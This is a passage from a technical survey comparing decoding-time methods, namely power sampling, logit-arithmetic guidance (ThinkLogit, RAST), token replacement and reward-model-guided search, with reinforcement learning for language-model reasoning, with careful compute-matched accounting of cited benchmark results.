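After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA Diamond, better than with any of the samplers. Phi reached 43.6% on MATH500, 3 percentage points lower than with Power-SMC. Training the base version of Qwen2.5-7B failed because the model collapsed into very short answers.

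The collapse happens because the target itself favors short texts. Mittal and colleagues' training run with log-probability as the reward failed for the same reason. On a base model, a perfect power sampler might therefore do worse than imperfect ones, which avoid the problem because they never explore very short answers. Instruction training seems to protect against the collapse by teaching a model how long an answer should be.

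This is a strong objection to the usual explanation of power sampling, but a weaker objection to using it. The Instruct result suggests that the power distribution can be a good target when the starting model is already suited to the task. The samplers also improve mathematics scores across several models. With Qwen2.5-32B, Ji and colleagues report 74.8% on MATH500, compared with 68.2% at low temperature. They give no RL score at that size. With Qwen3-4B, which had already been tuned for reasoning, Power-SMC raised the score from 73.6% to 77.8%.

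The Qwen3-4B tests also show that low temperature can hurt models that write long reasoning. It reduced the model's HumanEval score from 46.8% to 40.8%. Azizi and colleagues suggest that sharpening from the first token makes such a model finish its reasoning too early. Their method, which raises $\alpha$ gradually over the first 100 tokens, scored 50.6%.

### Which of these comparisons used equal compute?

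Karan and Du compared one power-sampled answer, with all its rewrites, to one plain answer from each of the other models, so power sampling used about 12 times as much compute per query. Azizi and colleagues used the same number of sequences for Power-SMC and best-of-64, but they also compared Power-SMC with a single GRPO answer. Guo and colleagues matched some budgets when testing parts of their own method, but their main table takes the competing scores from other papers. Talwar and colleagues used 16 sequences for best-of-N and 64 in their diagnostic run of Power-SMC. If the scored runs also used 64, best-of-N came within a point of Power-SMC on MATH500 with a quarter of the sequences. They did not include a GRPO model.

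Ji and colleagues came closest to an equal comparison with reinforcement learning by applying power sampling, with the same settings, to DeepSeek-Math-7B and its RL version. With one ordinary answer each, the base model scored 36.2% on MATH500 and the RL model 49.2%. With power sampling, they scored 46.4% and 50.2%. Power sampling reduced the gap from 13 points to about 4 because it helped the base model much more than the RL model. But the RL model still scored higher with a single ordinary answer than the base model did with power sampling, and it used a small fraction of the compute per query.

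## How much of the gain can a guide model transfer, and at what cost?

Power sampling uses only the base model's probabilities, whereas a guide model adds the effects of earlier training, usually on a much smaller network. In the most direct test so far, a 14-billion-parameter guide trained with RLVR transferred about 85% of the gain that a 32-billion-parameter target gets from the same kind of training, and a 1.5-billion-parameter guide transferred about 27%. But the larger guide nearly doubles the compute per token, and running it alone would have achieved most of the same gain.

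### Adding one model's training to another's logits

At each step, the target, the trained guide and the guide's untrained version all process the same text, and the decoder combines their logits:

$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{trained}} - \ell_{\text{untrained}})$$

The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1. Here is one step with a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Next token | Target | Untrained guide | Trained guide | Difference | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
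|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 67% | 31% |
| The | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 24% | 19% |
| Wait | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +2 | 2 | 9% | 51% |

Training made the small model much more likely to write "Wait" here, and adding the difference in its logits to the target's logits makes the target more likely to write it too. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the target would give "Wait" a probability of 24%. Where training did not change the small model's logits, the difference is zero and the target's probabilities do not change.

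Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced this procedure as proxy tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, building on earlier work that steered a model with an "expert" and an "anti-expert". Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues had proposed the closely related emulated fine-tuning in a late 2023 preprint. Liu and colleagues point out that the sum can also be read as a small trained model that receives the benefit of large-scale pretraining. This reading suggests using the trained guide on its own as a baseline, which is easy to forget.

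The formula for ideal KL-regularized training gives some reason to expect the method to work. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, rearrange it to show that the log-ratio of the trained to the untrained guide's probabilities acts as a reward. Applied to whole answers, the sum becomes

$$\tilde{p}(y) \propto p_{\text{target}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{trained}}(y)}{p_{\text{untrained}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

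At $\alpha = 1$, this is the distribution the target would reach if it were trained to the optimum on the guide's reward with the same penalty. The actual decoder only approximates it, because it rescales the probabilities after every token without accounting for possible continuations. Low-temperature sampling only approximates power sampling for the same reason. The argument also requires the small model's reward to be informative about a much larger model's text, which only experiments can establish.

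A guide can work with a target that has a different vocabulary. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues match each token once, in advance, to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary. With this mapping, a Qwen guide improved Llama, OLMo and EXAONE targets on MATH-500 by up to 25.9 points. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts every model's predictions to bytes. In its test, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 models guided Llama-3.1-8B, and the combination consistently did better than either the target or the small trained model alone. One guide can therefore serve several model families, which strengthens the economic case for reuse.

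### A small distilled guide closes 30% of the gap

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues call their version ThinkLogit. In their main experiment, the target is the base model Qwen2.5-32B, and the guide is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, paired with the model it started from, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They sampled eight answers per problem at temperature 0.6, with a cap of 8,192 tokens. For comparison, they tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training the target on 800,000 examples. Scores are average accuracy in percent.

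| Benchmark | Guide alone | Target alone | Guided target | Distilled 32B | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 25% |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 | 38% |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 | 26% |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 | 21% |
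| Average | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 60.2 | 30% |

The guided target beats both of its components on all six benchmarks, so the method combines the large model's knowledge with the small model's training. On AIME 2025, though, it beats the guide by less than half a point, so the guide alone achieves almost the entire gain with about 4% as much compute per token.

A larger guide transfers more of the gain. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the guide, the target scored 35.8% on AIME 2024 and 69.9% on AMC 2023, closing about two-thirds of the gap on each. Running the two 7-billion-parameter models raises the compute per token to 1.44 times that of the target alone. The paper gives no score for the 7-billion-parameter guide by itself, so it's unclear how much the target contributes to these results.

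The researchers also trained the small guide further to correct the target's errors, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. Each pair had a correct answer from one model, sometimes the target and sometimes the guide, and a wrong answer from the other. This training raised the six-benchmark average to 43.5% but lowered the coding score from 54.1% to 52.4%, probably because all the pairs came from mathematics.

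Accuracy depended heavily on the mix of training pairs. With no extra training, accuracy on AMC 2023 was 62.2%. Training on both pairs in which the guide was right and pairs in which the target was right raised it to 63.7%, but using only the first kind lowered it to 57.2%, and using only the second lowered it to 51.9%. Collecting the pairs took nearly 29,000 answers from the 32-billion-parameter target, so this version requires significant compute upfront even though the target's weights never change.

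### Guided answers are much longer

In ThinkLogit's measurements, guidance cut the target's speed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, which is 33% more time per token for 9% more FLOPs. The prototype runs its three models one after another. Running them in parallel should recover much of the lost speed, but ThinkLogit did not measure this. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model generated 9.1 tokens per second.

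Length matters far more than speed. An earlier version of the paper, with the same AIME 2025 scores, gives an average of 1,103 tokens for the unguided target and 5,977 for the guided one. Each guided answer therefore takes about

$$\frac{5{,}977 \times 35}{1{,}103 \times 32} = 5.9$$

times the compute of an unguided one. At the measured speeds, an answer takes 13 minutes instead of under two.

The extra compute used by each guided attempt changes how ThinkLogit's pass@k results should be read. On AIME 2025, four guided attempts solved more problems than 16 unguided ones, which Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues describe as a fourfold increase in sample efficiency. But four guided attempts use as much compute as 24 unguided ones, and the paper's curves stop at 16 attempts, so they don't show that comparison. At k = 16, the DPO version led the unguided target by about 17 points, but with equal compute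 the unguided target would get about 91 attempts.

Nobody has published that score, but a lead of 17 points could easily disappear over that range. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 31% of AIME problems at k = 16, 43% at k = 64 and 52.5% at k = 128. The model and the set of contests are different, so these results show only that a similar gain is plausible.

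Extra length alone doesn't explain ThinkLogit's pass@1 gain. When the researchers made the target keep writing by replacing its end-of-text token with "Wait", it wrote about 8,000 tokens per answer and scored 7.1% on AIME 2025, slightly below its normal 8.3%. This is a good control for one long answer, but it doesn't show whether a vote over six short answers, using the same compute as one guided answer, would match the guided 19.2%.

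The strength setting also calls for caution, because accuracy can fall sharply on either side of a default that works across benchmarks. The current version of the paper describes $\alpha = 1$ as a robust default that needed no retuning. In the earlier version, $\alpha = 0.5$ lowered AMC 2023 accuracy to 36.6% and $\alpha = 1.5$ lowered it to 41.9%, both far below the unguided target's 57.2%. Guidance from the first token gave 50.9%, so that version left the first 100 tokens unguided.

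### Guides trained with reinforcement learning

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the 30% figure measures the transfer of distillation. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues also tried two guides trained with reinforcement learning. One-Shot-RLVR-1.5B, which was trained with GRPO on one or two problems (the two versions of the paper differ), raised Qwen2.5-32B from 14.6% to 17.5% on AIME 2024 and from 8.3% to 11.2% on AIME 2025. DeepScaleR-1.5B had RL on top of distillation, so the researchers paired it with a distilled target, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025.

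Gains of two to three points are hard to separate from noise on a contest of 30 problems. With eight answers per problem, a gain of 2.9 points is seven more correct answers out of 240. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues evaluated one RL model six times on AIME 2025, its scores ranged from 20.4% to 23.3%, also a spread of 2.9 points. However, all four of ThinkLogit's score changes were gains. The clearest evidence for transfer comes from 262 harder MATH problems in the earlier version, where One-Shot-RLVR raised the target's score from 50.8% to 61.1%. It made no difference on AMC 2023.

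ThinkLogit has no RL-trained 32-billion-parameter model to compare with, so it can't give a recovery rate for reinforcement learning. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate. It uses the same formula, again at full strength, but takes both the guides and the RL-trained version of the target from SimpleRL-Zoo. This comes close to the clean comparison described earlier, because the guides and the RL-trained target belong to the same model family and had similar training.

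The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics. The average covers all six benchmarks, and the recovery column averages the six recovery rates. The last column does not account for differences in answer length.

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average score | Average recovery | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 68.6 | 3.3 | 52.5 | 45.3 | 0% | 1 |
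| Target with 1.5B guide | 73.7 | 12.5 | 54.7 | 49.3 | 27% | 1.09 |
| Target with 7B guide | 79.0 | 16.4 | 58.4 | 53.7 | 63% | 1.44 |
| Target with 14B guide | 80.7 | 18.3 | 65.2 | 56.2 | 85% | 1.88 |
| 7B RL model alone | 76.3 | 15.6 | 55.9 | 50.9 | 30% | 0.22 |
| 14B RL model alone | 78.2 | 14.4 | 58.7 | 53.5 | 65% | 0.44 |
| 32B RL model | 81.3 | 27.6 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 100% | 1 |

(For the smallest guide, the paper lists a recovery rate of 84% on the Minerva benchmark, but its own scores imply 33%. The 27% average uses the corrected figure. The smallest guide also ran with a different prompt from the one used in its training, which may have held it back.)

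Recovery rises steeply with the size of the guide, and Ouyang and colleagues found that it also rises with the similarity between the logit changes in the small and large models. The two "alone" rows make the result less impressive. The 14-billion-parameter RL model recovers 65% of the gain by itself. Adding the 32-billion-parameter target brings another 2.7 points on average and takes 4.3 times as much compute per token. For the same compute, a user could draw four answers from the 14-billion-parameter RL model and take a vote, but RAST doesn't include that comparison.

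RAST's recovery rates on AIME also depend on an unreliable baseline. The base model's score of 3.3% comes from greedy decoding, which gives one answer per problem, so the model solved one of 30 problems. ThinkLogit reports 14.6% for the same base model, averaged over eight sampled answers. With that baseline, the largest guide's recovery on AIME would fall from 62% to 28%, though this is only a rough estimate because the two setups differ in prompt, temperature and output cap. On AMC 2023, the same substitution would lower recovery less, from 74% to 65%.

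Guidance also improved target models in other settings, but these had no RL version of the target for comparison. An 8-billion-parameter guide raised Llama-3.1-70B from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH500 and from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K. A 7-billion-parameter coding guide raised a 14-billion-parameter target's average score across three programming benchmarks from 62.1% to 66.5%.

### What RAST saves and what it costs

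RAST does not lengthen answers as ThinkLogit does, because SimpleRL-Zoo's models write short answers. On MATH500, the target with the 14-billion-parameter guide averages 592 tokens per answer, compared with 659 for the 32-billion-parameter RL model. At these lengths, the guided target uses about 1.7 times as much compute per answer as the RL model and is slightly less accurate, so anyone who already has the RL model has no reason to use the guide.

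Any compute saving has to come from training. With the same recipe, training a 14-billion-parameter guide takes 14/32 of the compute needed to train the target. In the earlier example, where one GRPO pass used as much compute as 480,000 plain answers, training the guide instead saves the equivalent of 270,000 plain answers. At equal answer lengths, each query then uses an extra 0.875 of a plain answer, which cancels the saving after about 309,000 queries per pass. With 7-billion-parameter guides, the saving lasts for 857,000 queries, but average recovery falls from 85% to 63%.

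Ouyang and colleagues describe the benefit in terms of memory instead, and estimate a reduction in GPU memory of up to 50%. The estimate overstates what ordinary training requires, because it counts three full models in memory during GRPO, including a critic (a reward-predicting network), which GRPO doesn't need. Generation, however, takes more memory, because the weights of the target and two 14-billion-parameter models take 120 GB, compared with 64 GB for the target alone.

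The paper reports that a run through MATH500 or GSM8K takes about 30 minutes on A6000 GPUs, and the smaller contests take three to five minutes. It gives no time for unguided decoding on the same machines, so the slowdown is unknown.

With the largest guide, RAST matched or exceeded the RL model's pass@k on all six benchmarks, for k up to 32. But at equal compute, the RL model would have had about 60 attempts on AIME rather than 32. Under majority voting, the RL model was clearly ahead on AIME and AMC even at equal k, so RAST's additional coverage helps mainly when a checker is available to identify correct answers.

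### How many tokens does reinforcement learning change?

RAST is based on the idea that reinforcement learning changes a small number of token choices in a similar way at every model size. In a preliminary test, Ouyang and colleagues fed 50 answers written by the 32-billion-parameter RL model into its base model. At 95.2% of positions, the base model's most likely next token was the one the RL model had written.

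In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared full next-token distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, or about 0.69. In answers to AIME 2024 problems, more than 98% of positions showed almost no divergence between Qwen2.5-32B and its SimpleRL version. For DAPO, a less constrained training method, the figure was over 83%. Divergence was highest at the beginning of an answer, with a smaller rise at the end.

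Training a model to imitate written solutions changed many more positions. That might be why ThinkLogit was so sensitive to the strength of its distilled guide, while RAST's accuracy held up for strengths from 0.3 to 1.5. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Meng and colleagues also swapped tokens between the models to test whether these few differences mattered. Inserting a small fraction of the RL model's tokens into the base model's text progressively recovered the RL gain, and inserting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the RL model's text lowered accuracy to the base level. Where the distributions differed, training had mostly moved probability among tokens that were already candidates, which fits the view that RL reweights what the base model can do.

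### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues turned such swaps into a simple decoder. Their main pair is Qwen3-4B-Base and an RL model they trained from it with GRPO. At every step, the decoder compares the two models' most likely tokens. It samples from the base model if these agree and takes the RL model's token if they differ. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with a cap of 8,192 tokens, about 4% of the tokens came from the RL model.

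| Method | Pass@1 | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| RL model's token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.32% | 100% |

The 95% interval for the 90.5% figure is 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, replacement recovered 107% of the gain for this pair, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B. Power sampling recovered 18% to 27% on the same three pairs. On AIME, it did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling, and more of its answers ended in repetition or without a result. Its success on MATH-500 therefore doesn't seem to carry over to harder problems that need long answers.

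Replacing four percent of the tokens means about 250 replacements per answer, and each one changes the text from which the base model continues. With replacement, the average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the RL model's average of 6,504.

The first replacement was always "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. Forcing that one word and then letting the base model write the rest recovered 35% of the gain, with no extra compute except for the longer answers it may produce. The 35% is less reliable than the 90.5%, because forcing the slightly longer "Alright, I", which follows the RL model's opening more closely, recovered only 17%.

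Part of the effect may also have little to do with reasoning. In 43% of the answers with replacement, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was about to continue the chat format instead of solving the problem. A prompt better suited to a base model might have removed some of the same difficulty.

Most of the gain comes later in the answer, and the third row of the table helps explain this part. At a disagreement, the decoder both stops sampling at random and uses the RL model's token. Taking the base model's own top token at those positions added only 1.5 points to the opening's effect. Using the RL model's tokens added another 3.7 points.

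One AIME 2025 problem asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. Two families of solutions contribute 51 and 67 pairs, and the base model's usual approach never checked whether they overlap. In one answer with replacement, the base model's top token after the total of 118 would have started a new section, but the RL model's token, "Wait", replaced it. The base model then wrote most of the overlap check itself, found that one pair belonged to both families, and reached the correct answer, 117.

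Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule doesn't work, because the word helps when something needs checking and a fixed rule can't identify those places. When the researchers forced it wherever the base model began a new section after a formula, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words.

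### Token replacement at equal compute

Replacement also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, replacement solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, the RL model 61.4%, and the base model 61.6%. Replacement's lead over the RL model has a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11 points, but its lead over the base model is not statistically significant.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues state that they compare equal numbers of attempts, not equal compute. Each attempt with replacement runs two models over 6,217 tokens, while the RL model runs once over 6,504. An attempt with replacement therefore uses about 1.9 times as much compute, so an equal-compute comparison at k = 256 would give the RL model about 490 attempts. The researchers drew 512 answers per problem from the RL model, enough to calculate this score, but their published figures stop at 256. The RL model gained 5.3 and 4.3 points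 in its last two doublings of attempts. Going from 256 to 490 attempts would probably bring it to about 65%, which would cut replacement's lead from six points to two or three.

The published scores allow a comparison at smaller budgets. Token counts in the table include every token that each 4-billion-parameter model processes, and the budget is about 832,000 tokens per problem. Answer lengths come from a separate run with 16 attempts, and the replacement score is interpolated.

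| Method | Tokens per attempt | Attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3,248 | 256 | 61.6% |
| RL model | 6,504 | 128 | 57.1% |
| Token replacement | 12,434 | 67 | about 55% |

At equal compute, the ranking reverses and the base model leads, because its short answers allow more attempts. With twice the budget, the RL model makes 256 attempts and solves 61.4% of problems, while replacement makes 134 and solves about the same share. The base model had already passed that level with half the compute. Replacement's solve rate is still rising faster than the RL model's, so replacement may well overtake it at larger budgets.

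These scores assume a perfect checker. When majority voting chose among 16 answers, the RL model was right on 25.8% of the problems, replacement on 24.2% and the base model on 16.7%. At equal compute, the RL model would have had about 30 answers to vote among, compared with 16 for replacement.

### Why replacement saves no training

The decoder needs the RL model at every token, so that model must already be fully trained. Sampling from it directly gives a slightly higher pass@1 for about half the compute. Zhang, Lu and colleagues therefore present replacement as a way to locate the gain, not as a practical decoding method.

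Using the RL model at fewer positions would save almost no FLOPs. The base model's uncertainty predicts very well where the two distributions differ most, though not which token to use there, so a decoder could skip the RL model elsewhere. But to choose even one token, the RL model has to process all the text before it. Skipping positions would still shorten the wait, since a model can read a stretch of finished text in parallel.

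To save training, a smaller model would have to supply the tokens. RAST does something similar in a softer form, and its recovery falls from 85% to 63% to 27% as the guide shrinks. This drop would be expected if most of the useful changes depend on the content of the problem. A small guide can pass on a habit such as stopping to check, but choosing the right next step requires some ability to solve the problem. None of these studies tested this directly by taking replacement tokens from a small RL model in the same family and counting all of its training compute.

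## Does search with a learned scorer close the gap?

On MATH500, search with a learned scorer can make a 7-billion-parameter model more accurate than RL models of the same size that answer once. But this can take hundreds of times as much compute per question, and the scorer is trained on the same kind of correctness labels as an RL model. The better-known claims that small models with search beat far larger ones depend on leaving out some of the compute.

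### Scoring an unfinished answer

A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem and a partial solution and scores each step, usually between 0 and 1. A value model predicts the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer.

Early PRMs learned from human labels that marked individual steps as right or wrong. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained a scorer on a public set of such labels and found it easy to exploit, even with plain best-of-N. They suspected this was because GPT-4 had written the labeled solutions, while their own solutions came from Google's PaLM 2.

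The labels for training a process reward model (PRM) can be generated automatically. The model finishes a solution several times from the end of each step, and a program compares the final answers with the key. If six of eight continuations are correct, the label for that step is 0.75. A PRM trained this way is a value model, and its scores estimate how likely one particular model is to reach the correct answer. A stronger model might recover from a confused start that a weaker one can't, so the same partial solution should get a different score for each.

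### One round of beam search

Beam search uses these scores while the answer is still being written. Suppose the search has four partial solutions and a budget of 16 candidates:

1. The target model writes four possible next steps for each partial solution, which makes 16 candidates.
2. The scorer rates each candidate.
3. The search keeps the four with the highest scores.
4. It discards the other 12 and starts the next round from the four survivors.

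When the solutions are complete, the search picks one final answer, often by adding up the scores of all solutions that agree.

If a solution has ten steps of 50 tokens, the target generates 16 × 500 = 8,000 tokens for a 500-token answer. This is the same number as in best-of-16, although the search discards three-quarters of each round's text. The scorer also has to read those tokens. If it is as large as the target and keeps its intermediate results between rounds, the search takes 32 times the compute of a plain answer. If it rereads every partial solution from the beginning in each round, it processes 44,000 tokens, and the total rises to 104 times. The target also has to wait for the scorer after every step.

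Lookahead search takes even more compute. To score each step, it has the model write up to $k$ further steps and the scorer rate the result. Snell and colleagues count this as $k+1$ times the budget of beam search.

### Snell and colleagues' comparison with a larger model

Snell and colleagues produced the first widely used FLOP-matched comparison between search and a larger pretrained model. They ran search with PaLM 2-S*, a base model prompted with a few worked examples, on the 500 MATH test problems. They sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts.

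With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. As the budget grew towards 256 samples, beam search often did worse than best-of-N, and lookahead search generally did worst of all. On the two easiest groups, using more compute for beam search lowered accuracy. On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest group no method made much progress. Choosing the search method separately for each group nearly matched best-of-N while using 16 samples instead of 64.

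They then compared the searched model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave a single greedy answer. Pretraining takes about three times as many FLOPs per token as generation. If the larger model has $M$ times the parameters and $R$ is the ratio of tokens generated in use to tokens seen in pretraining, equal total compute lets the small model generate

$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

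times as many tokens as a plain answer. The same reasoning gives the budget for a comparison with an RL model of equal size. Khatri and colleagues' estimate for R1-Zero put reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pretraining compute, so for answers of equal length the multiplier becomes $1 + 3 \times 0.0375/R$.

| $R$ | Search budget against a model 14 times larger | Search budget against an RL model of equal size |
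|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 1.7 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 1.1 |
| 22 | 16 | 1.005 |

Against the larger model, the search won on easy and intermediate problems when $R$ was small. The larger model was usually better on hard problems or at high $R$. But the last column shows why this doesn't settle the comparison with reinforcement learning. Search had a large budget because training the larger model would have taken 13 times the small model's pretraining compute on top. RL training is far cheaper than that, so at the same levels of use, search would get almost no extra samples. (In a small benchmark test $R$ is close to zero and search gets many more.)

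Some of the compute accounting also favors search. Snell and colleagues count only the tokens generated by the target model, not the scorer's compute. Including a scorer of equal size would halve the number of samples the budget allows. They acknowledge that they don't count the 2,048 samples used to judge difficulty, which is eight times their largest search budget. The FLOP-matched results also rely on the answer key to sort problems by difficulty, and a user wouldn't have that key. The larger model in the comparison uses neither voting nor search.

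### Can a 1-billion-parameter model beat one with 405 billion?

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes the most striking claim for small models that use search. It tested instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and two distilled reasoning models, using scorers with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, it reports the best combination of scorer and search method. Snell and colleagues chose their settings on half of the problems and measured accuracy on the other half. Liu and colleagues describe no such split in their main text, so their scores may be somewhat too high.

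With 512 samples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 71.4% for one greedy answer from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a difference of four problems in 500. On AIME 2024, the 1B model scored lower than the 405B model, 10.0% to 23.3%. The 3-billion-parameter version beat the 405B model on both benchmarks, 75.6% to 71.4% on MATH500 and nine problems to seven on AIME.

These scores come from a small target model and a scorer working together, and the scorer may be much larger than the target. The two 7-billion-parameter scorers that worked best both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which scores 79.8% on MATH500 with one answer per problem. Someone who can run such a scorer could run that model instead and beat the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llamas with search on MATH500, though it scores only 13.3% on AIME.

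Liu and colleagues also report that their small models used fewer inference FLOPs than the large ones, but their figures seem to leave out the scorer. If the total for the 3-billion-parameter Llama covers MATH500, it is enough for the Llama alone to generate about 102,000 tokens per problem, or 400 for each of 256 answers. An ordinary solution is roughly that long, so the total leaves hardly any compute for a scorer.

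The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 also appears to overstate R1's compute. The published numbers match a count of all 671 billion of R1's parameters, but R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion for each token. The last column below corrects for this and assumes a 7-billion-parameter scorer that reads every token once.

| Model | Published inference FLOPs | Corrected estimate |
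|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, searched | $3.1 \times 10^{17}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, one answer | $4.3 \times 10^{17}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, searched | $8.2 \times 10^{17}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ |
| DeepSeek-R1, one answer | $4.0 \times 10^{18}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{17}$ |

Both rankings reverse. The searched Llama uses 2.4 times the compute of the 405-billion-parameter model, and the searched distilled model uses about seven times as much as R1. Even with a scorer of 1.5 billion parameters, the small Llama would use more compute than the large one. The small models still need much less pretraining, but in the comparison with R1 the advantage shrinks from a factor of 79 to about four. That figure also excludes the compute used to train R1, the distilled model's teacher.

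The distilled model beat R1 on only one of the two benchmarks, although the paper's abstract suggests it beat R1 on both. It scored 83.3% to R1's 79.8% on AIME, a difference of about one problem, and 95.2% to R1's 97.3% on MATH500.

### Against RL models of the same size

A less famous comparison in the same paper is closer to the question here. It applies search to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and compares it with 7-billion-parameter models trained to reason, which each generate one answer per problem.

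| Model and method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one answer | 76.8 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, majority vote | 83.6 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, search with 7B scorer | 88.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, search with 72B scorer | 91.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zero | 77.2 | 33.3 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME (RL) | 79.2 | 26.7 |
| Satori-Qwen-7B (RL) | 83.6 | 23.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (distilled) | 92.4 | 63.3 |

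Search beats every RL model on MATH500. On AIME, search with the smaller scorer ties with the best RL model, and both solve 10 of 30 problems. So search closes the gap to these RL models if we ignore compute. Search also comes close to the distilled model on MATH500 but remains far behind it on AIME.

At the largest budget tested, 256 samples, search takes about 512 times the compute of one plain answer with a 7-billion-parameter scorer and about 2,900 times with the 72-billion-parameter scorer. A majority vote without a scorer already matches or beats all three RL models on MATH500, so much of the lead comes from giving one side many samples. The RL models were scored without a vote, and they came from different groups with their own training data and starting points, so the scores can't be turned into a recovery rate.

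The gain from search also shrinks as the target model improves. Going from one greedy answer to the best search method raised the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen's MATH500 score from 31.6% to 76.4%, but the 72-billion-parameter model's only from 83.8% to 91.8%. Step-by-step search worked best for small targets, while best-of-N worked better for large ones.

### Search on top of a reasoning model

Long reasoning rarely divides into clear steps. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) therefore uses a value model that can score any position in the text, so the search can extend and compare blocks of tokens. The value model has 1.5 billion parameters and guided distilled DeepSeek models with up to 14 billion parameters. If it processes each token once, it adds only 11% to the compute of the 14-billion-parameter model.

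The method reached higher accuracy than majority voting or best-of-N could, and it matched their scores with fewer FLOPs. Because the comparison counts FLOPs, it is better evidence about search than one that counts samples. But the models used in the search had already learned to reason from R1, so the experiment shows what search adds to such training and can't show that search replaces it.

Results of this kind may not carry over from one model to the next. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several ways of using compute at generation time under identical conditions, generating more than thirty billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. The best strategy depended on the type of model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget.

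### Two uses of the same labels

The main objection to treating scorer-guided search as an alternative to reinforcement learning is that the scorer was also trained on correctness labels. GRPO uses an answer key to change the target's weights, while the automatic labeling described above uses one to train a second network that then guides the target.

The formula for ideal KL-regularized training shows how close the two are. Let $V$ be the probability that the base model reaches a correct answer after a given next step. With a reward of 1 or 0, the ideal RL model chooses that step with probability proportional to

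$$p_{\text{base}}(\text{step})\left[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,V(\text{step})\right]$$

Suppose two steps are equally likely under the base model, and one leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and the other 10%. At $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal RL model takes the better step 75% of the time. A decoder with a perfect value model could take it at the same rate without changing the base model's weights. Beam search is greedier, since it drops the weaker step when the beam is full.

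The experiments therefore compare using the labels to train a scorer with using them to train the model itself. That is a good engineering question, but a win for search wouldn't show that a base model can do without such labels.

Producing the labels for search also takes a lot of compute. For the 7,500 problems in the earlier GRPO example, four solutions per problem, ten steps per solution and eight continuations from each step would require 2.4 million continuations. These would average about half the length of a full answer, so generating them would take about as much compute as 1.2 million full answers, compared with 480,000 for one GRPO pass. These settings are only an illustration, and fewer continuations would take less compute but give noisier labels. Still, training a scorer doesn't necessarily take less compute than training the target.

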